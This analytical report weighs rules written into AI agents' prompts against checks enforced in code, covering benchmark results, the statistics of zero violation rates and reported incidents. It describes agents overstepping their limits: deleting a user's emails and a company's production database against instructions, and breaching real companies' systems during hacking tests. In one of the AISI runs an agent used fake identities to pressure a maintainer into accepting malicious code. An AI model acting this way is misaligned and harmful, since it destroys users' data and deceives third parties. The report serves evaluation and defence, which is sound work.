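The two enforcers checked the recordings made without the policy. One was a content filter that searched the visible text for signs of sensitive material, such as dollar amounts and words like "salary". The other, Sentinel, was the paper's own checker, which had a map of the organisation.

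| Arrangement | How Wu and Gong measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Live | Violations in 286 of 300 risky cases (95.3%) |
| General rules in the prompt | Live | Violations in 122 of 300 risky cases (40.7%) |
| Content filter | Replay | Missed 182 of 304 violating runs (59.9%) |
| Sentinel | Replay | Missed 37 of 304 violating runs (12.2%) |

(The 304 violating runs are the 286 from risky cases and 18 in which an agent unexpectedly broke a rule in a control case.)

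The filter is fixed code, yet it let through a larger share of violations than the prompt did. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from a replay and the other from new runs, and Wu and Gong meant the filter as a simple reference, not as a stand-in for a commercial product. But it shows that a code check that examines the wrong information can do worse than a well-chosen instruction. The filter and Sentinel each raised five false alarms, so their results differ only in the violations they missed.

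Sentinel's advantage is clearest when steps that are harmless on their own combine into a violation. In one example, an agent reads an overview written for partners and then an internal quarterly report, and emails an outside partner a summary of both. Like FORGE, Sentinel keeps track of what the agent has read, so it blocks the email. The filter could catch it only if the summary contained one of the filter's patterns.

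General rules in the prompt helped a lot even though the agents still lacked the decisive facts. An agent that knows some documents are restricted can decline or ask, even if it can't tell which ones. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke a rule in 15 of 60 risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. Wu and Gong counted violations in the control cases (17 of 300 with the rules in the prompt) but not unnecessary refusals, so the results don't measure how much legitimate work the extra caution prevented. The baseline is probably also higher than with a neutral prompt, because every agent had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

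Of Sentinel's 37 misses, 13 were in control cases where an agent did something its rules did not cover. In 10 others, Sentinel asked for clarification instead of blocking the action. Wu and Gong counted these as misses because Sentinel did not stop the action by itself. In actual use, the outcome would depend on whether the person who answered knew that the document was restricted.

These results assume that the map is complete. Wu and Gong define F(v) as the set of facts needed to detect a violation v, such as a document's intended audience or whether a contact is still active. Sentinel can be expected to detect v only if the map contains all of F(v). The benchmark was designed so that the map contains these facts for every violation, but a real company's records will often be missing or out of date.

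To test how gaps in the map affect detection, the researchers randomly removed people and documents from it and measured the share of violations Sentinel still caught.

| People and documents left in the map | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

(The series starts at 100%, so it evidently uses an easier set of violations than the main comparison.)

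The share caught varied widely around the averages, depending on which entries were removed. With 90% of the entries left, it ranged from 65% to 100%. Removing a single outside contact who appeared in many cases lowered it by 23.3 percentage points. Sentinel caught 20% with an empty map, through rules that need only information about the current session.

Sentinel raised no false alarms at any level, presumably because it allows an action when it can't find the person or document involved. A version that blocked these actions by default would catch more violations when the map is incomplete, but it would block email to every new contact. Wu and Gong suggest asking the user in such cases. That may work for an unfamiliar recipient, but it won't help much with the onboarding folder, where the user doesn't know that one of the files is restricted.

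### Incident-response plans and rules that never fired

A checker can also judge a complete plan before anyone acts on it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's security operations centre, the team that responds to cyberattacks. A model reads the incident data and proposes a plan from a catalogue of five actions, including collecting forensic evidence, isolating a computer and restoring one. The model can't carry out any of these actions, and a human analyst reviews the plan.

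Two models each wrote a plan for every incident, both with and without the policy in the prompt. All 800 runs finished, each producing one plan. A deterministic checker then removed every proposed isolation or restoration that lacked recorded approval. Because the checker edited existing plans, the figures before and after checking refer to the same plans.

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Plans with a violation before checking | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
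|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36.0% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87.0% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54.0% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47.0% | 89 | 9 |

The violation rate fell to practically zero in all four arms after checking. It had to, because the same rules define a violation and determine what the checker removes. The rates before checking are more informative. They measure what this report calls attempted violations, since nobody executed the plans.

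Adding the policy to the prompt more than doubled Claude's violation rate and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. Barbieri and colleagues don't identify the cause. Nearly all of Claude's increase came from restorations, so the rule that mentions them may have led Claude to add a step it would otherwise have left out. Claude may also have assumed that it could propose a restoration because an analyst would review the plan and could get approval. If so, the proposal was reasonable, and a checker that sent it to a supervisor would be more useful than one that deleted it. The software can do this, but the main results use deletion.

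The definition of approval also affects the comparison with people. The analysts' own plans for the same 200 incidents had no violations, but the public data contain no approval logs. The approval status of the analysts' actions comes from the rules that translated their recorded tasks into the catalogue. The checker removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations from the models' plans, exactly the numbers that the models had proposed and the analysts had not taken. This suggests that a restricted step counted as a violation if the analyst had not taken it, in which case the analysts could hardly have had any violations. This definition would also explain why the checker never removed a step that the analyst had taken, which Barbieri and colleagues present as evidence that enforcement preserves useful work.

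Two of the four rules were never broken. One of them requires containment when an incident shows a particular sign that an attacker has gained remote control of a computer. None of the 200 incidents contained that sign, so no plan could break the rule, and the lack of violations doesn't show how the models would behave if the sign appeared.

The other rule requires the team to collect forensic evidence before it restores a computer. The models could have broken this rule in any of the 431 restorations they proposed, but they put evidence collection first every time. This is evidence of compliance, though only for these two models and this small catalogue.

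Barbieri and colleagues also tried a larger set of 18 candidate rules on the same incidents, and 17 of the rules activated. This shows that the checker can insert missing steps and correct their order as well as remove actions, but it doesn't measure either model's violation rate under those rules.

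## Incidents with agents in use

The experiments measured violations in situations that testers set up. Incidents can reveal failures that no tester thought of. They can show that an agent acted against a written instruction, or that a technical limit was missing or misconfigured. But people who report incidents rarely know how often similar agents did similar work without one, so a list of incidents doesn't give a violation rate.

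### An instruction lost from a long conversation

In February 2026, OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Palumbo and colleagues also used in a FORGE demonstration, deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails. Fortune (2026) identifies Yue as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her larger main inbox.

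The rule was part of a chat message, and the agent seems to have lost it because the inbox was so large. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Here the summary apparently omitted the rule. If so, the agent no longer had the rule when it deleted the emails, and did not decide to break it. Repeating the rule before every action, like the reminders in the REDAgentBench replays, might have prevented the deletions.

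In her post about the incident, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue writes that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. She ended all its processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). Her messages telling the agent to stop were also prompted constraints, and they failed too. The agent later admitted the violation and promised not to repeat it, but that promise was only a message in the conversation, so the next compaction could remove it too.

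A code check would have been simple here. Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. If she later wanted it to delete emails, the mail tool could have held each batch until she approved it on a screen the agent couldn't operate.

### A deleted database and a rule about Git

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database, with its customers' live data, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by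 deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. He says the rule is consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project's rules, so the model would have received it as text. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so a program that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the deletion. Most engineers would read the rule more broadly, since losing a database is worse than losing some code history.

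Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it quoted this rule and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The agent wrote this after the deletion, in answer to Crane's question. It shows that the model could recognise the deletion as a breach when asked, but it is poor evidence of why the model acted. The request that deleted the volume is much better evidence of what happened, and neither company disputes it.

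Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's access tokens (digital keys) could be restricted. The agent had used a token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He says that Railway offers no way to limit a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion. But Crane needed a token limited to managing domains, and none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation.

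Railway also had a check that would have made the mistake harmless, but it applied only when a person deleted a volume through the company's dashboard. The software then waited 48 hours and allowed an undo, whereas it carried out a program's request immediately. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the check did not cover every route to the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since added the delay to requests from programs and has recovered all the customer's data. Both are the vendor's claims about its own service, and Crane wrote a day after the deletion that his company was running on a three-month-old backup.

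Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the services agents connect to. He also reports that in December 2025 a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed a failure of this kind to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. If Crane's second-hand account is right, the written instruction and the enforcement in code both failed.

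### A test network connected to the internet

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the testing firm Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a simulated organisation that shared its name with a real company. The test system was mistakenly connected to the internet.

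Isolation is a code-enforced constraint, and a strong one when it works, because a model can't reach a company without a network route to it. Gulf News mentions no instruction to leave real companies alone, and the testers may have seen no need for one on a closed network. The agent may even have mistaken the systems it was attacking for its assigned target at first. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether models obey prohibitions, but it shows what can happen when the operator relies on a technical limit and nobody notices that it is missing.

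Google says that the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real, and that it caused no damage. No independent party has confirmed this, and neither Google nor Irregular has disclosed which version of Gemini was involved. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular had also run the tests in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The shared contractor may explain part of the pattern, so the incidents at the four developers may not be independent findings about their models.

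### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Public registers now collect such cases. The AI Incident Database, which groups news reports by incident, has an entry for the PocketOS deletion that includes *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor lists the deletion of Yue's emails as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). These registers record harm or a risk of harm, so they omit the tasks that agents complete correctly.

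Suppose a register lists ten cases in a year in which an agent deleted data against instructions. Those same ten cases give a rate of one in a thousand if agents had 10,000 opportunities to do so, and one in a million if they had ten million.

The count of ten would also be incomplete, and the missing incidents would not be a random sample. Crane's post had six million views by 28 April, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), but the loss of a folder of old drafts would hardly have drawn as much attention. Companies can also keep incidents quiet. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July, but Google confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A register based on news reports would have missed them for about four months.

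Incidents are an even weaker basis for comparing prompts with code. Suppose nine of the ten deletions happened where the only protection was a rule in the prompt. If 90% of comparable agent work has only that protection, prompts and code have the same incident rate. If only half does, the rate with prompts is nine times higher. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how much agent work relies on prompts alone.

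In hindsight, an investigator can always name a check that would have stopped a harmful deletion, and that check must have been missing or broken, because the deletion happened. When a check works, the result is usually just a log entry that goes unreported. Every known incident therefore lacked a working code check by definition, and this can't show how often such checks fail.

A single well-documented incident can still disprove a claim that something is impossible, and it can reveal what tests have left out. Yue's agent had behaved well on a test inbox that was apparently too small to trigger compaction. Tests of prompted rules that use only short conversations would miss the same failure.

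### Ten of 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few incident reports that give the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. In July 2026, it ran seven models on simulated networks that they were supposed to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

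This was a test, but the actions took place on the live internet. After a security alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, so its count doesn't depend on which cases somebody chose to publicise. The report also gives enough detail to separate the results by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
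| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The 8.2% is therefore an average over very different models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The rate also depends on the unit. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's longer technical report by the company Chaos Labs, counts 212,840 messages in total, which works out to one unsanctioned action per 11,200 messages.

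A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 122 runs would extend from about 4.5% to 14.4%, but it assumes that the runs were independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases form a few connected clusters, most of them from one sustained line of activity. If that one agent had behaved differently, several of the others might have had nothing to build on. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than this interval, and the published counts are not enough to calculate it.

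It is also unclear how many of the actions broke a rule that the agents had received. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt named the networks that were in and out of scope but set no rules for using the public internet. Out-Law quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI confirms that it gave no specific instruction against social engineering (manipulating people to get access). It had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Most people would find it obvious that a hacking exercise doesn't permit deceiving strangers, and a model should probably infer that too. But the 8.2% figure measures how often agents went beyond what AISI intended, not how often they broke a stated prohibition.

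Some prompts were also wrong. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. These errors don't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because some occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

The test conditions are a further reason not to treat 8.2% as a deployment rate. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it left the internet open for agents to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. No separate program approved or blocked individual actions, so the prompt was almost the only limit on where the agents went. The task also called for breaking into computers, unlike the work of an agent that answers customers or sorts invoices. AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that they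 were dealing with real people, and an agent that believes everything around it is simulated may act differently than it would in ordinary work.

These differences probably make the rate higher than it would be for the same models in everyday use, but they don't show by how much. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An operator who wants to know the rate in its own deployment would have to count both the violations and the runs without any, with its own filters and permissions in place.

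AISI is now adding network controls that restrict what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. It already used such network controls in all its other evaluations. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

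## What a zero violation rate shows

Microsoft reports a violation rate of 26.67% for rules in prompts and 0.00% for its Agent Governance Toolkit, based on a test with only 60 prompts. The small sample is one reason for caution, but there are more serious doubts that a much larger test of the same design would not resolve.

### The 60 prompts behind the Microsoft figures

In *Securing MCP*, Microsoft describes the test as an internal red-team evaluation of its own system. It used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. With only safety instructions in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft paraphrases as "more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded." The post gives no matching figure for the toolkit.

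Both figures appear on the Python Package Index (PyPI) page for *Agent Control Plane*, an open-source package. Its benchmark has the same split of 45 and 15 prompts and the same 26.67%, so it is almost certainly the same test. The package comes from the GitHub account of Imran Siddique, a Microsoft engineer. The author's note to *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) names him as the toolkit's creator.

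| Measure | Safety rules in the prompt | Enforcement program |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 26.67% | 0.00% |
| Valid requests refused | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Average output, in tokens | 26.1 | 0.5 |

A rate of 26.67% could be 4 of 15, 8 of 30, 12 of 45 or 16 of 60, among other fractions. It is most likely 12 of 45, because that fits Microsoft's paraphrase. If the rate were for all 60 prompts, the 16 violations would have to be among the 45 adversarial ones, and Microsoft could have written "more than one in three".

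The adversarial prompts form three groups of 15: direct violations such as destructive database commands, prompt injections, and attempts to manipulate the agent with misleading context. Neither account gives a rate for each group, so the 12 violations could be spread evenly or all fall in one group. In the second case, the prompted rules would have failed against 80% of the attacks in that group and none in the other two.

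It is also unclear whether the baseline was a language model. Neither Microsoft's post nor the PyPI page names one. The benchmark's README reportedly describes the baseline as simulating a language model with a safety prompt. This could mean that a script produced the answers, in which case whoever wrote it determined the violation rate, or that a real model was given a sample prompt, in which case the rate describes that model. The short list of commands for reproducing the result has no step for connecting to a model, which is consistent with a script but does not prove that one was used.

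The token counts raise the same doubt about the enforcement arm. Half a token is too short for a tool call, so either no model wrote anything in that arm or the count left out what it wrote. In practice, a model has to write a proposal before the program can block it, so an operator should not expect the 98% saving in tokens advertised on PyPI.

The package's policy engine checks actions, so something also had to turn each prompt into an action. In the package's examples, ordinary code passes the engine a finished action, such as a database query containing "DROP TABLE users", and the engine rejects it. If the benchmark worked this way, its author chose the action that represented each prompt, and the 0.00% shows that the rules block those 45 actions.

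The project that published the enforcement program also published the prompts. According to PyPI, they follow a taxonomy called "Red-Teaming Agentic AI". Microsoft says they map to the Agentic Top 10, a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP. Neither account says who wrote the individual prompts or whether the same person wrote the rules.

Both arms accepted all 15 valid requests, so the zero violation rate did not come from blocking every request. But the agent can still fail to complete a request that the program allows, and the benchmark does not report task success.

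Readers therefore cannot tell from these two accounts whether either arm used a language model, which model it was, what its safety prompt said or how often each prompt ran. Microsoft refers readers to a separate file for the full method. The 26.67% figure appears in the toolkit's README but not in the launch announcement, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), which warns that "no security layer is a silver bullet." A developer's blog post, maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, calls the figure a bold claim.

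### How much a row of zeros rules out

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each test case, independently of the other cases. The probability that it completes n cases without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, as in the prompt-only arm of the invented payment test, the probability of seeing no violations is 33% with five cases and 3.5% with 15.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

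(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, p is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to medical researchers in 1983, for studies in which no patient had a given side effect.

| Independent cases, no violations | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
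|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would have shown at least one violation. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which may well be far lower. (Some software reports a two-sided interval instead. It leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so for 45 cases the limit is 7.9% and not 6.4%.)

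Testers can also use the rule of three to work out how many cases they need. To support a claim of "fewer than one violation in 1,000 cases", they need about 3,000 cases without a violation. One violation among those 3,000 would raise the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

For Microsoft's benchmark, the upper bound on the violation rate in the enforcement arm is 6.4%. If the prompt arm had 12 violations in 45 cases, its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 41%. These ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It is still unclear what each arm consisted of and what the 45 cases represent. The evidence on over-blocking is weaker, because a program that wrongly refused one valid request in six would still allow all 15 valid requests in the test about 6% of the time.

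The same formula applies to the AI Security Institute's figures. Five of its seven models had no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if those models behaved alike and the runs were independent, a true rate of up to 6.6% would be compatible with zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate was 2.9%, so the zeros do not show that the five models were safer than Sol.

Only cases in which the agent could have broken the rule count toward n. One of SOCpilot's rules applied to none of its 200 incidents, so n is zero for that rule and the data are consistent with any violation rate. An agent can also be too weak at a task to reach the point where it could break a rule. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* tested agents in a simple grid world where a general safety principle conflicted with the task. It found an "illusion of compliance", in which agents often followed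 the principle because they were bad at the task, not because they chose to. A more capable model with the same prompt might break the rule.

When a proof covers the enforcement program, as with FORGE, the trials test only whether the proof's conditions hold. Five trials without a leak are weak evidence that they do, since on their own they are consistent with a leak rate of up to 45.1%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the situations that matter. Benchmark designers usually invent or select their cases, so the bound applies to hypothetical further cases chosen the same way. An operator has to judge how closely those cases resemble real requests.

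### Fifteen prompts run twenty times each

Running each prompt repeatedly is an easy way to make a test look large. Running 15 prompts 20 times each produces 300 runs, and entering n = 300 in the formula gives an upper bound of 1.0%.

Suppose an agent always breaks a rule on 10% of the requests it will meet and never on the rest, so its true violation rate is 10%. A random set of 15 prompts has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of including none of the requests that cause violations. If it includes none, all 300 runs will be clean, and so will another 300 on the same prompts. With 300 different prompts, the chance of including none would be about two in 100 trillion. The repeated runs here therefore provide only as much information as 15 cases, and the correct upper bound on the violation rate is 18.1%.

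At the other extreme, every prompt could be equally risky, with each run an independent draw. Then 300 runs of 15 prompts really are as good as 300 cases. Real agents fall somewhere between. Survey statisticians describe such data with an effective sample size. For k prompts with m runs each, it is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how alike the runs of one prompt are, from 0 for no more alike than runs of different prompts to 1 for identical.

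| ρ | Effective number of cases in 300 runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103.4 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 15 | 18.1% |

The bounds in the middle rows are approximate because the formula was not designed for counts of zero. A test without violations also can't be used to estimate ρ, since all its runs have the same outcome. The cautious choice is to set n to the number of different prompts.

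Tests that did produce failures suggest that ρ can be high. One Slack attack accounted for 33 of the 43 scored successes against FORGE's provenance policy, and one airline task accounted for seven of the eight failures of FORGE's translated policies. Different prompts can also be near copies. Fifteen wordings of "ignore your instructions and delete the table" mostly test one idea, so even counting them as 15 cases may overstate the number of independent tests.

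Repeated runs help measure how erratic an agent is. If an agent breaks a rule on a certain prompt in 10% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of showing a violation, and 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing at least one. Repeated runs are useless for testing a fixed program that checks a fixed action, because the result cannot change.

The Agent Control Plane project reports standard deviations, p-values and an ablation study of seven configurations, each run with five random seeds. If all five seeds used the same 60 prompts, the runs would still cover only 60 prompts. The project's PyPI page also describes a power analysis "confirming sufficient sample size". Such an analysis can show that a test is large enough to detect a difference between two arms, but not that its prompts resemble the requests an agent will get.

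### Situations that the test leaves out

A test with an unlimited number of independent cases can still miss a whole kind of situation. Divide the requests in actual use into kinds numbered 1 to K. Let w₁ be the share of requests of kind 1 and r₁ the violation rate for that kind with the enforcement program running, and so on. The rate in deployment is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

A test has its own mix of cases, with shares v₁, v₂ and so on, and measures

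T = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + v_K r_K

If the testers include no cases of some kind, v is zero for that kind, so its violation rate does not affect T, however high it is.

Suppose the bill-paying company gets 10,000 requests a month. For 9,600 of them, the encoded rules cover everything the written policy forbids. The other 400 fall under clauses that nobody turned into code, and the agent violates the policy in 25% of these.

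| Kind of request | Requests per month | Violation rate | Violations per month | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded rules match the policy | 9,600 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| No encoded rule | 400 | 25% | 100 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100% |

The company has 100 violations a month, but its test finds none. With 30,000 test cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. More runs would tighten this bound, but it applies only to the first kind of request.

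Drawing the cases at random from a month's real requests would help much more. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 requests with no encoded rule, and the agent would break the policy in about three of them. Only 4.9% of such samples would show no violation. Someone would have to compare each run with the written policy, because a program that checks runs only against the encoded rules would mark all 300 as compliant.

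Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes several gaps of this kind in the company's own toolkit. In one example, the policy permits an agent to read a database and to send Slack messages. The agent can then read the customer list and post it to a public channel, because the toolkit evaluates each action separately. In another, an agent finds a confidential HR document through a permitted search and summarises it in a permitted message.

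A toolkit with this gap can score zero only if no test case exposes it. Some of the 45 adversarial prompts may combine several actions, but each of those must have included at least one action that was forbidden on its own. An operator whose agent can both read customer records and post messages would need to add cases in which only the combination of actions is forbidden.

The toolkit's log would not reveal the omission either. Microsoft says the log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, so the customer list would appear as two allowed actions. A dashboard that counts denials or rule breaches would show nothing wrong. An organisation could run the toolkit for a year and report zero violations from its logs while still having the same 100 violations a month as the company in the example.

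PowerLens attributes its remaining violations to settings that no rule covered. If that is correct, counting only breaches of encoded rules would have missed them.

R also depends on how the program is set up. Microsoft warns that if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policy files, it allows every action by default, although the governance dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends default-deny for production. A benchmark that the toolkit's developers run with the right files loaded cannot measure how often customers forget to load them.

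Some settings let an action through even after the program has detected a problem. Siddique describes a feature that has an agent declare its planned actions. If the agent departs from the plan, the operator can choose a hard block, which denies the action, or a soft block, which raises an alert and lowers the agent's trust score but lets the action proceed. The sample code in his post, for an agent that may transfer up to $1,000, uses the soft block. A test would overstate the protection if it counted such alerts as successes, as ActPlane's replay could with notifications.

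The weights in the sum can change after deployment. Customers learn which requests work, and attackers look for requests that no rule covers. If requests without an encoded rule rose from 4% to 12% of the total, the company would have 300 violations a month instead of 100, with the same agent, rules and test result. Attackers would probably raise the 25% too.

### Tests written from the same specification as the rules

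Most developers start with a specification, a precise description of what the agent may do. They use it to write the enforcement rules, create test cases and label each case permitted or forbidden. Anything missing from the specification is therefore also missing from the rules, cases and labels, so the test cannot detect the omission.

The currency problem in the $500 rule illustrates this. The company's specification says "reject transfers above 500", so the programmer compares the amount with 500. The tester writes cases with amounts of 120, 480, 501 and 900 and labels the last two forbidden, and the program gets all four right. Neither of them thinks of a payment of 450 pounds, which is worth more than $500, because the specification doesn't mention currencies. Testing a thousand more amounts wouldn't reveal the problem if those tests also ignored currency.

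A zero in this design shows that the program does what the specification describes. Software engineers call this verification and use "validation" for checking whether the specification describes what people need. A company that wants to know how often its agent will break the written policy is asking about validation.

Circularity can also come from how cases are selected, as in PolicyGym, or from how a violation is defined, as in SOCpilot. Both studies measured something else as well, and the circularity does not invalidate their other results.

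Microsoft's benchmark may have the same problem, but the published accounts are inconclusive. The package's PyPI page lists a jailbreak detector with more than 60 attack patterns and a red-team dataset with more than 60 attack vectors. If the detector's patterns came from the dataset's prompts, the benchmark may have tested the detector on attacks it was written to catch. The similar numbers could be a coincidence, and the page doesn't list which parts of the package were active in the benchmark.

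A circular test is still useful as a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. Suppose a programmer renames the tool "transfer" to "send_payment". The $500 rule still checks for "transfer", so it no longer applies to any payment. Rerunning the old test cases would reveal this within minutes, before the problem showed up with a real invoice. These cases should come from the specification, because the test checks whether the program still follows it.

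Enforcement software needs many such tests. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 for the toolkit. Siddique's post describes five industry demonstrations that can run without a live model, so a developer can test the full enforcement process with scripted actions. A script suits this purpose because it produces the forbidden action every time, while a live model might never propose it. The result is misleading only when someone presents it as an agent's violation rate.

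Operators also have good reason to build tests around their own policies. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, a tool for evaluation and regression testing that starts from the user's specification. The company argues that generic benchmarks miss failures because they aren't built around the user's policies, agent or situation. That seems right, since no public benchmark contains the operator's $500 limit, and an agent could do well on all of them and still overpay the plumber. But a tool that starts from a specification will miss whatever the specification leaves out, so its user also needs some test cases from another source.

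### Tests that could break the zero

A zero is more informative if the test had a realistic chance of finding violations. Developers can create that chance by holding out whole families of rules. For example, if an airline's policy covers cancellations, baggage and compensation, they can build and adjust their method of encoding rules on cancellations and baggage only. They then encode the compensation rules once, without seeing any test cases for them, and make no corrections before the test. The result on compensation indicates how well the method would work on a new policy. Palumbo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with the three airline tasks that they kept out of the translation. Holding out individual cases from a family that the developers have already worked on is a weaker test, because a correction made for one case often fixes similar cases.

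Independent authors can supply cases that the developers would not think of. They need the written policy and a list of the tools, but they should not see the encoded rules. For the bill-paying agent, an outside accountant might try an invoice in pounds, or ask the agent to schedule a payment with a tool the check doesn't cover. The accountant should also label the cases from the written policy. If the developers relabel a case after their program gets it wrong, they should publish the change and the reason, because some changes will be corrections and others will restore the circularity.

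The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute ran their joint test of data leaks independently, but with the same set of scenarios. Each built its own pipeline, with separate software for the agent, the simulated users and the tools, so an error in one pipeline could show up as a disagreement between the two. A situation missing from the shared scenarios, however, was missing from both results. The test was still hard enough to be informative, since none of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

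Testers can also remove a rule and see whether the result changes. In the invented payment test, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 20 of the 100 inviting runs with the $500 code check in place. If the testers delete the check, executed violations should rise from zero to about 20. If they stay at zero, something else was preventing them, perhaps another rule or the absence of any suitable case, and the testers have no evidence that the check works.

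Changing a rule slightly is a more demanding test than deleting it. If the limit changes from $500 to $600, only a case with an amount between the two will reveal the change. A set of $900 invoices may invite violations, but it would still show none because both limits block them. Software engineers call this method mutation testing. If a policy has 20 rules and the test detects changes to only 14 of them, its zero violation rate is no evidence that the other six are enforced. A model with the rule in its prompt may also comply after the check is gone, which hides the missing check. Sending the forbidden actions directly to the enforcement program avoids this problem.

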